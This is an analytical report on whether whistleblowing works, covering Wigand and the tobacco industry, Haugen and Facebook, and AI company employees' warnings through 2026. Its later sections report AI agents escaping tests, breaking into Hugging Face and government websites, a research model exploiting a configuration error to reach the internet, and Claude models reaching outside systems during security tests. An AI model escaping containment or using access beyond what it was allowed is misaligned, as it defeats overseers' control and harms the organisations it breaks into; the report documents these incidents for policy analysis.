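In *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), Near and Miceli counted a warning as effective only if the practice ended within a reasonable time, at least partly because of the warning. They complained that research on what makes warnings effective was "woefully absent", although nearly 40 American states had passed laws to protect whistleblowers.

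Their model has five parts, which Gao and Brink (2017), in *Whistleblowing studies in accounting research*, use to organise later experiments:

- **The whistleblower.** People with more credibility and power are harder to ignore.
- **The recipient.** The person who receives the report needs to believe it and be able to act on it.
- **The wrongdoer.** A junior employee is easier to stop than a chief executive.
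- **The wrongdoing.** Credible evidence helps, but an organisation is less likely to give up a practice that it depends on.
- **The organisation.** Its climate and structure matter, and so does whether its members think whistleblowing is appropriate.

The model's point about practices that an organisation depends on is the most discouraging part for AI researchers. A bank can dismiss a trader who falsifies records and carry on as before, but a frontier AI company can't stop building more capable models and remain a frontier company. It could still give up narrower practices, such as cutting safety tests short.

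Later studies found that employees' reports of misconduct can change what companies do. Wilde, in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, compared companies that employees had accused of misconduct with similar companies that had faced no accusation. The accused companies then misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively, for at least two years after the year of the accusation. The sample covered 317 listed companies between 2003 and 2010, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing linked to decrease in financial misconduct*.

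Every case in Wilde's sample involved an employee who had complained of retaliation to the US labour regulator, so the study offers little evidence about quieter reports. The accused companies had also been unusually likely to misreport beforehand, so some of the improvement may just be a return to normal, though the comparison group reduces this concern.

Regulators are also more likely to penalise companies when a whistleblower helps them. ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) describes a study by Andrew Call and colleagues that linked whistleblowers' involvement to an 8.5 per cent higher likelihood of financial penalties for the company and a 6.6 per cent higher likelihood of criminal sanctions for the employees under investigation. Enforcement also began sooner. Whistleblowers may be more likely to come forward in the worst cases, which would explain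 some of the difference.

This evidence is encouraging, but it concerns accounting and tax, where rules are detailed and regulators can inspect the books and fine the company. Miceli, Near and Dworkin thought in *A Word to the Wise* (2009) that laws punishing organisations for ignoring whistleblowers would do more than laws against retaliation, which hadn't proved very effective.

### Jeffrey Wigand and the tobacco companies

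Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist, became vice-president for research at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson in 1989 and worked on a safer cigarette. The company dropped the project and fired him in March 1993. It then sued him for telling a colleague about his severance terms, and he settled by signing a lifelong confidentiality agreement, according to *Jeffrey Wigand*, a page from the American documentary series Frontline.

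The first damaging documents came from a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, not from Wigand. The paralegal had secretly copied thousands of pages, and The New York Times published some of them on 7 May 1994. In a 1963 memo, Brown & Williamson's top lawyer had written that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Three weeks before the Times article, the heads of seven tobacco companies had sworn to Congress that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive.

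Wigand first visited the Food and Drug Administration on 18 May, under the code name "Research", according to a PBS timeline. On 23 May, Mississippi announced a lawsuit to recover the $940 million it had spent treating sick smokers. So neither the leak nor the first state lawsuit depended on him.

He mainly helped other people understand and use the evidence. He explained to FDA head David Kessler how companies chemically altered nicotine to make it stronger, and by the end of that summer he had helped the agency obtain thousands of pages about it. The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Insider Interviewed* (1995) reported that he testified in November 1995 for Mississippi's lawsuit against 13 tobacco companies, and that a judge sealed his testimony.

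The CBS programme 60 Minutes had interviewed Wigand that August. CBS held the interview back because Brown & Williamson might sue it for billions of dollars, claiming it had interfered with his confidentiality agreement. The Wall Street Journal obtained his sealed evidence and published it in January 1996, and 60 Minutes broadcast his story the following week. The agreement delayed the broadcast by several months but did not keep his evidence out of a court case.

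The states were plaintiffs that the tobacco companies couldn't easily blame. The companies had won every lawsuit for forty years, according to Frontline, and juries had tended to think that smokers chose to smoke. The states had made no such choice, but they had paid for smokers' treatment through Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. They could also afford a long case and demand documents from the companies.

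Those documents were probably more important than any witness. *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999) reports that lawsuits in the 1980s had produced about 1.7 million pages. According to *Open doorway to truth*, the settlements that followed the states' lawsuits eventually made about 70 million pages public. Wigand's testimony may have been the most important evidence from a person inside the industry, but lawyers would have had much of the written evidence without him. Frontline's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco* goes further and calls his testimony the most important evidence of any kind from inside the industry.

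The companies' united front also broke in March 1997, when Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, settled with 22 states and admitted that cigarette makers had known of the dangers, as the state attorneys general recount in *The Tobacco Settlement*. That June the industry agreed to pay $368.5 billion and drop its lawsuits against Wigand. But Congress had to approve the deal, and Senator John McCain proposed a much tougher bill. The companies withdrew their support in April 1998, according to Frontline, and the Senate dropped the bill that summer.

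In November 1998 the four largest companies signed a smaller agreement with 46 states, worth about $206 billion over 25 years. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* describes it as "much watered-down". The agreement ended billboard advertising and the use of cartoon characters in cigarette marketing. The FDA claimed the power to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it had no such power. Congress granted that power in 2009, fifteen years after Wigand's first visit.

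This was a partial success by Near and Miceli's standard. The companies stopped denying that nicotine was addictive and paid a lot of money, but they still sell cigarettes. Wigand lost a job that paid $300,000 a year, and by 1997 he was teaching high-school science for $30,000.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen worked at Facebook from 2019 to 2021 as a product manager on a team that dealt with election misinformation. Before leaving, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion. She gave them to Congress, the SEC and The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories based on them in September 2021. She revealed her name on 60 Minutes on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

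The most quoted finding came from Facebook's research on Instagram, the photo-sharing service it owns. Among teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies, 32 per cent said Instagram made them feel worse. The company replied that on 11 of the 12 problems it had asked about, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both statements were accurate, but the research relied on what teenagers said about themselves, so it couldn't establish how much harm Instagram caused.

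Haugen got an enormous amount of attention, and hearings soon followed in several countries. Laws came more slowly, and most of them weren't hers.

| Place | Her evidence | Legislation | Under way before she spoke? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Senate subcommittee, October 2021 | The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended | No; senators introduced it in February 2022 |
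| California | None needed; legislators had the published documents | A 2022 law on designing online services for children, which a federal judge blocked in 2023 | Its model, a British code, was already in force |
| United Kingdom | Parliamentary committee, October 2021 | Online Safety Act, October 2023 | Yes; the government published a draft in May 2021 |
| European Union | European Parliament, November 2021 | Digital Services Act, October 2022 | Yes; the Commission proposed it in December 2020 |

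The EU law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Haugen's disclosures strongly supported all three requirements, but the 2020 proposal already included them. She probably made the British and European laws easier to pass and harder for the companies to weaken. In Washington, where she got the most publicity, work on the bill began after her testimony, but Congress had still not passed it nearly three years later.

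The company's own changes were quicker but smaller. On 27 September 2021, before Haugen had revealed her name, it paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13. It added reminders to take a break that December and tools for parents the following March. In 2024 the company, by then called Meta, put teenagers into accounts with stricter default settings, but by that time it was also facing lawsuits. Thirty-three states had jointly sued it in October 2023 over harm to young people, following an investigation that began weeks after Haugen's testimony.

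Meta didn't adopt her central proposal, to stop ranking posts by how much reaction they were likely to provoke, though it did offer a chronological feed on Instagram as an option. Her work on misinformation achieved even less, since Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025. The company also restricted access to some internal discussion groups shortly after the leak, so employees could see less of each other's research on harm.

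Haugen told the SEC that the company had misled investors about these problems. The SEC is not known to have brought a public case against the company. But because her complaint alleged a breach of existing law, it protected her better than a general warning about a lawful product would have.

### What made the warnings effective

Both cases shared the same five advantages, and research on fraud supports the importance of several of them. But two famous cases can't prove which conditions are necessary, and people remember warnings partly because they worked. A researcher who warns of a future AI catastrophe has some of these advantages, usually in a weaker form.

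Tobacco executives could dispute Wigand's claims, but not a memo from their own lawyer. Strong evidence can lead to reform even when legal protection is weak. Apaza describes a Peruvian case in which videos and thousands of pages of documents led to large government reforms, although the whistleblower had no legal protection and lost their job.

Internal documents from AI companies would be less shocking than the tobacco memo. The memo was so damaging because the companies publicly denied what it contained, whereas the heads of several AI companies already say publicly that AI could cause human extinction. An AI company's documents would be most damaging if they showed that it had broken a promise, such as one about how long it would test a model before release. No document can prove that a catastrophe will happen, but one could show that executives had received a specific estimate of the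 risk and hidden it.

These warnings achieved more when they reached a body with power to act. Mississippi could sue, demand evidence and collect money. The FDA investigated for years but couldn't regulate cigarettes, so Wigand's information had more effect in court than at the agency, which received it first. Haugen likewise got more from parliaments that were considering a bill than from a Senate subcommittee that wasn't.

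An AI researcher can report to California's attorney general or testify to Congress, but no American agency has clear power to stop a company from training a lawful model. The EU can restrict or withdraw a dangerous model from its market, though the company could keep using it elsewhere. Reporting to American or EU authorities is still better than telling no one, and either could act on a narrower complaint.

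All the cases in the fraud research involved alleged breaches of existing law, and the tobacco lawsuits rested on claims that the companies had deceived the public. Racing to build superintelligence is legal. A researcher at a listed company could follow Haugen and argue that executives misled investors about safety, or report a breach of the rules on disclosing incidents. The risk is that this smaller complaint replaces the larger one about the race itself. A company can correct a misleading statement, pay a fine and continue with the strategy that alarmed the researcher.

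Wigand's allies included the FDA's head, Mississippi's attorney general, and lawyers who stood to earn enormous fees if the states won their lawsuits against tobacco companies. Haugen had the support of a legal charity, a newspaper, and senators from both parties. The atomic scientists also did better once they had allies outside the laboratories. AI researchers can find journalists, politicians and campaigners fairly easily, but lawyers who work for a share of the damages are much harder to attract, because nobody can claim damages for a disaster that hasn't happened.

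Wigand came forward when the leaked documents were already news and the first state was about to sue, and Haugen after Britain and the EU had drafted their laws. These cases suggest that an AI researcher's warning will have more effect while officials are deciding something, although someone who has just seen an alarming test result may not be able to wait.

The comparison with AI is weakest on whether the danger is real. By 1994, scientists outside the tobacco industry had been showing for decades that smoking kills, and the US Surgeon General had said so in 1964. Wigand only had to show what the companies knew and did, which an insider is best placed to do. The evidence that Instagram harms teenagers was more disputed, and Haugen's disclosures changed less, though American legal protections for online companies also limited their effect. With AI, the main dispute is over the size of the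 danger, and a leak from one company can't settle that.

The other difference is time. The tobacco settlement came four and a half years after Wigand's first visit to the FDA, and it compensated states for harm already done. The EU law came one year after Haugen spoke and the British law two, though both had already been drafted. A researcher who expects a catastrophe within three years would have to hope for a response as fast as those laws, and compensation afterwards would be no use.

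Smaller accidents reduce both problems. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 had a victim, a date, technical logs and possible breaches of law. An employee who can show that managers rejected a warning about that kind of failure has a case much more like Wigand's than an employee who forecasts extinction does. The smaller case can't prove the forecast, but it gives investigators a reason to demand the documents that would help them judge it.

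## What public warnings at AI companies have changed

Several times since 2018, an AI company has changed course soon after its own employees criticised it in public. The criticism was not necessarily the cause, since companies also change course because of money, politics and accidents. In 2026, for example, AI agents were escaping from tests and breaking into other organisations, which would have alarmed executives and politicians even if no researcher had spoken publicly.

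### How to tell whether a warning worked

Five questions help to show whether a warning caused a change:

1. What did the people who gave the warning ask for?
2. What did the company or government then do? Cancelling a contract counts for more than issuing a sympathetic statement.
3. How soon did it act? A change within weeks is more likely to be a response than one that takes years, but a complicated change within days was probably already under way.
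4. What else could explain the change?
5. Did the change outlast the publicity?

Nobody can know for certain what would have happened in September 2026 without Jacob Coxon's resignation, but the effect of a warning can be roughly estimated. For example, if a company had a 40 per cent chance of pausing its training within a month anyway, and a warning raised that to 80 per cent, there is a 50 per cent chance that the warning made the difference if the company pauses, since (80 − 40) / 80 = 0.5. If the company already had a 70 per cent chance of pausing and the warning raised it to 80 per cent, the figure falls to about 13 per cent. The best guide to what a company would have done anyway is what it was doing before the warning.

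### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon use AI to pick out objects in drone footage, under a programme called Project Maven. Most staff learned of it early the next year. Employees wrote a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project immediately, and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,000 people had signed by early April 2018, and about 4,000 eventually did, nearly 5 per cent of the staff of Google's parent company, Alphabet. About a dozen employees resigned.

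On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company wouldn't renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Six days later, Pichai published a set of AI principles. He wrote that Google would not design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

There is very good evidence that the protest caused this. Google had shown no sign of wanting to leave the project before staff objected, and it acted within two months. Gizmodo reported that Greene told the meeting the backlash had been terrible for the company. Giving in also cost Google fairly little, because the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million, though managers had hoped it would lead to much bigger ones. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud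 contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary certifications.

Google staff asked the company to cancel its Pentagon contract for Project Maven and promise not to build warfare technology. Google let the contract lapse instead and made a narrower promise not to build weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

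On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the promises about weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. The weapons promise had lasted six years and eight months. Google could drop it without asking anyone because it had never put it into a contract that staff could enforce. By then staff also had less power to object, as the failure of their letter about the Pentagon's demands showed a year later.

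### The July 2026 letter on pacing AI

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the statement *Pacing the Frontier* and published it on 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signers wrote that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a "real risk" of progress accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said society might therefore need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

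*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy made on the first day, lists 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The total includes 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Coxon was among the signers, six weeks before he resigned. By early August the total was 1,324, according to the software blogger Simon Willison.

The signatories were still small minorities of their companies' staff. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprinted an estimate by the researcher Andrew Trask that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Trask took the headcounts from LinkedIn, so they are approximate and include salespeople and recruiters as well as researchers.

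Senior people were much more likely to sign. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed, as did Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads its safety and alignment work, also signed. Notebookcheck also lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own company.

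With signers like these, the letter can't have done much to change the companies' minds. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it once it was public, while Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters on 29 July that the company had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had already talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

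The statement may have changed what the companies knew about each other. John Schulman, now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented beside his signature that it "helps establish common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it too. An executive who privately wants to slow down, but expects rivals to race ahead, has much more reason to call for a slowdown after seeing the rivals' chief scientists sign the same statement. The statement's vocabulary also spread. Three weeks later OpenAI described a halt in its training as "pacing", and in September Amodei called for slower development in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

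Critics thought the signers had asked for too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the phrase "may need", used about the option to buy time, was evasive given how many experts think AI could destroy civilisation. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile, because people who disagreed about whether to slow down now could still agree to prepare. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that the signers' comments contradicted each other.

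The government had already shown that it could slow a release. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials' concerns had forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer endorsed the letter and called for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a process for safeguarding advanced models, though most of its details were confidential.

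President Trump was much less receptive. In late September he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) pointed out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that this put him at odds even with China's leader, Xi Jinping. The signers had asked for an international effort, and the White House announced nothing close to one that month.

### The weeks after Coxon resigned

Coxon's announcement reached far more people than any earlier warning from an AI company. Lichtenberg reported that within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had proposed a multinational treaty on superintelligence. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists most of what followed that month in order.

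| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation on X |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth case of a Claude model reaching outside systems during a security test |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development and promises to let in outside evaluators; Altman matches the promise |
| 18 September | Four chatbot subscribers sue Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down |
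| 19 September | Trump announces an "AI Force" and says he won't hinder the industry |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | OpenAI says it won't release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns |
| 29 September | Trump and company leaders sign an accord on safety; Cruz blocks a Senate bill |
| 5 October | New York City Council holds its hearing on AI |
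| 23 October | OpenAI announces that it has resumed the training |

The evidence that Coxon caused the later events is mixed when each event is considered separately. He can seem to have caused them all because he came first.

### The promises to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He said he had become convinced of this over the previous few months, and his first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Amodei also warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

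Amodei's plan had three steps. Vonk (2026) noted in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that Anthropic had committed itself only to the one about evaluators, who would get desks, badges and laptops inside the company. The other two were requests to everyone else. Amodei also wanted a waiver from American antitrust law so that rivals could coordinate, as Constantin (2026) explained in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis endorsed the essay but made no similar commitment. Amodei promised only to let outsiders in and said he would like everyone to slow down together, although people often describe the essay as a promise to slow down.

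In July, Amodei signed a request for the option to slow down, and by 12 September he was saying that companies must slow down. Coxon may have caused this change. The essay appeared four days after Coxon's resignation, and Amodei had publicly said that he mostly agreed with him.

However, arranging employee-level access for outsiders takes longer than four days, so some of the plan probably existed already. Altman replied on X that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", and in July he had said on a podcast that the company might have to do it. The resignation probably brought the essay forward and put more pressure on Altman to match the commitment, but it is unlikely to have given either man the idea.

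### OpenAI's two pauses

The pause of 25 September, when a company stopped training its best models, looks like the biggest result of the episode, though OpenAI had already paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer, before Coxon resigned. OpenAI gave two reasons for the earlier pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August: the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities.

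The two-week training pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

Another escape led to the September pause. One of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It then connected to another company's chatbot. That week, news also broke that OpenAI's agents had reached American government websites.

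凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report, describes how OpenAI tested the internet access it had left open to models in training after the Hugging Face breach. The company had closed many routes but kept some for measuring performance, keeping logs and checking identities. OpenAI had AI agents attack these remaining services, and they found a weakness in nearly all of them. Each weakness would have given a model a limited way to reach the internet.

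On 23 October, four weeks after the pause began, OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and its staff's use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The company said it had patched the weaknesses and would keep models in training off the internet until it thought its safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI paused in August after one escape, so it would very likely have paused in September after another even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic. If the chance of a September pause were 80 per cent without his warning in the news and 90 per cent with it, then, given that OpenAI did pause, the chance that he made the difference would be only about 11 per cent. He may have had more influence on how long the pause lasted and how publicly OpenAI explained it, though there is no direct evidence of either.

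### What Washington and New York did

Politicians talked a lot about AI safety but passed very little legislation. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claimed that the resignation had brought Cruz together with the senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a bill that would let regulators demand safety tests and block dangerous models. On 29 September, however, Cruz blocked a different safety bill, Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026). Warner had asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if one senator objects. Republicans blocked a second bill the same way. Objecting to unanimous consent isn't the same as voting against a bill, but the Senate then left Washington until after the November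 elections.

That day Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier in the month, signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies promised to set up internal controls and oversight teams, hire independent auditors, and let an independent committee review the auditors' findings. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice-president praised working with the companies rather than regulating them.

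Trump probably wouldn't have held such a ceremony if people hadn't been talking about AI risk that month, and Coxon was a large part of the reason they were. But the accord was a weaker alternative to the binding rules that many alarmed people wanted.

States moved faster, though mostly for reasons other than the warnings. California's governor signed two laws on independent AI evaluators and auditors on 9 September, but the legislature had already passed them. Florida asked for OpenAI to be barred from developing new models without independent safeguards.

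The New York City Council's hearing is easier to connect to Coxon because its speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to appear. The Straits Times reported beforehand that two other former insiders, Alex Turner from Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo from OpenAI, were expected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to send representatives only after Menin's office warned that it might subpoena them, and the council did subpoena SpaceX's AI unit. One of Menin's bills would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay. Others would let people harmed by AI sue its developers in some cases, and would require outside checks on some systems before companies used them in the city. A city can't stop a company from training a model in California, so the hearing mattered mainly because it got executives and their critics to answer questions in the same room.

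### Whether public opinion moved

In a poll that AP-NORC published on 8 October, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. That can't simply be credited to Coxon, because a large majority favoured caution long before he resigned. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 72 per cent of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. The two polls asked different questions, so the lower figure doesn't show that worry has fallen.

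The politics of data centres changed more in 2026. Lichtenberg cites polling that moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March. By September, 77 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried that data centres would raise their electricity bills. Politicians who wanted to be tough on AI companies already had a reason. This would help explain why Mrinank Sharma's similar warning in February drew a much smaller audience and no comparable political response.

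### The agents' breaches and the share sales

The escapes by AI agents are the most serious rival explanation, because they happened first and kept happening. On 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, the sponsors of the strongest state AI laws called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Gottheimer had cited the breaches when he backed the July letter. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had set off a broader shift in how the companies thought about scaling up safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Coxon himself thought the breach had made a slowdown more feasible.

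In the seven weeks or so between OpenAI's disclosure of the breach and Coxon's resignation, OpenAI paused some training, and more than a thousand employees asked for the option to slow down. In the three weeks after he resigned, two chief executives called for an actual slowdown, the president signed an accord, and senators tried to rush through two bills. So the breaches were enough to change OpenAI's conduct, but the wider political reaction came only after Coxon spoke. New breaches were also coming to light throughout September, so his warning can't account for all of that reaction.

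The breaches also made his warning easier to believe. He was warning that companies might lose control of their models, and that had already happened on a small scale that summer.

Anthropic's share sale is a weaker explanation. The company went public on 19 November and warned in its filing that AI might pose "existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in filings partly because shareholders can sue if they leave them out. An approaching sale also gives a company a reason to look responsible, and giving evaluators a desk costs little. But investors were buying the prospect of rapid growth, so calling for slower development two months beforehand was a poor way to raise the share price. The sale may help explain why Amodei's firm commitment was limited and why he made the slowdown depend on rivals and governments, but it doesn't explain why he called for a slowdown at all.

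### What was left by December 2026

OpenAI's pause was over by late October. The company kept its ban on internet access during training, which is a real change to how it works, but it can end the ban whenever it considers its safeguards adequate. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but by mid-November the public could use a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 a week or so earlier. Much of the work on both models may predate the promises, so their release doesn't prove that the companies broke their word, but customers saw no slowdown.

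The companies have kept their promise to admit outside evaluators better than their other promises. METR has a team inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has invited four outside organisations, though it has offered them less access than Altman suggested in September.

No company had agreed with its rivals to slow down, and the antitrust lawsuit gave them reason to be careful about even discussing it. But Anthropic and OpenAI both kept calling for pacing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a follow-up in which Amodei proposed principles for a law, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. These ideas are more specific than anything either company had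 put forward in July, but they are still proposals.

The accord was still voluntary, and its value depends heavily on whether the people who check the companies are independent. The signs from the government weren't encouraging, as officials at the federal AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

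The table lists these outcomes alongside those of the two other campaigns by AI employees that got a clear answer. In one, OpenAI withdrew its exit agreements, and in the other, the companies responded to the February letter about the Pentagon.

| Warning | Request | Result | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff, 2018 | Cancel Project Maven and never build warfare technology | Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build weapons | Google dropped the promise in February 2025 |
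| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Freedom to criticise OpenAI after leaving | OpenAI ended the ban on criticism and released most former staff from it | No known reversal |
| Google and OpenAI staff, February 2026 | Refuse the Pentagon's demands, as Anthropic had | Both companies made agreements with the Pentagon | Nothing to reverse |
| July 2026 letter | US support for an international effort to make pacing possible | Endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic, but no such effort by the government | Both companies were still calling for pacing in December |
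| Coxon, September 2026: conduct of the companies | Stop racing towards superintelligence that nobody understands | Calls for a slowdown, outside evaluators, and a four-week pause at OpenAI that owed more to an escaped model | Evaluators in place; pause over; no agreed slowdown |
| Coxon, September 2026: government action | Costly measures, such as a temporary ban on improving models, if necessary | A voluntary accord, two blocked Senate bills and a city hearing | Accord in force but not legally binding |

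## How AI companies have treated employees who dissent

The campaigns that won concessions from AI companies mostly involved people who had already left or who signed a letter with hundreds of colleagues. Employees who objected alone or in groups of two or three have sometimes lost their jobs. In each of the best-known cases, the company gave a reason other than the objection, and the employee disputed it.

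### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied harms such as bias in AI systems. In 2020 they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and others. It argued that very large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training text and produce fluent prose without understanding it. That November, a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names.

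Gebru replied that she would take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and what they had objected to. Otherwise, she would agree on a date to leave. She also complained to an internal mailing list about how the company treated women and minorities, and told colleagues that their diversity paperwork made no difference. On 2 December, Google wrote that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and that her message to the list was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

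Gebru says that Google fired her and that she had not resigned, only offered to discuss a leaving date. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said that she had set conditions for staying and that Google was respecting her decision. He also said the paper had reached reviewers only a day before its deadline and had ignored too much relevant research. Neither side disputes that Google wanted the paper withdrawn or that Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving. Whether she resigned matters less than it seems, because Google could have answered her questions or agreed on a date, but chose to have her leave immediately. About 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

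Mitchell then searched her own work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru, reportedly with an automated script. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. It said she had copied confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Both accounts could be true, since gathering evidence of discrimination may well involve copying files against company rules. On the day it dismissed her, Google announced changes to how it handled sensitive departures, following an internal inquiry into Gebru's exit. It didn't publish the inquiry's findings.

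### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov, according to The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner was the ally of Ilya Sutskever in the headline.

Aschenbrenner gave his account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June. He had written a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a security incident, he sent it to some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning. He said that when OpenAI later dismissed him, it told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. The alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety precautions, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said he had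 removed the sensitive parts, and that OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns Leopold Aschenbrenner raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal. Nobody disputes that he sent the memo or shared the document. But the most damaging detail, what the company told him about the memo, comes only from him. The blogger thezvi introduced the story as what happened "at least according to Leopold".

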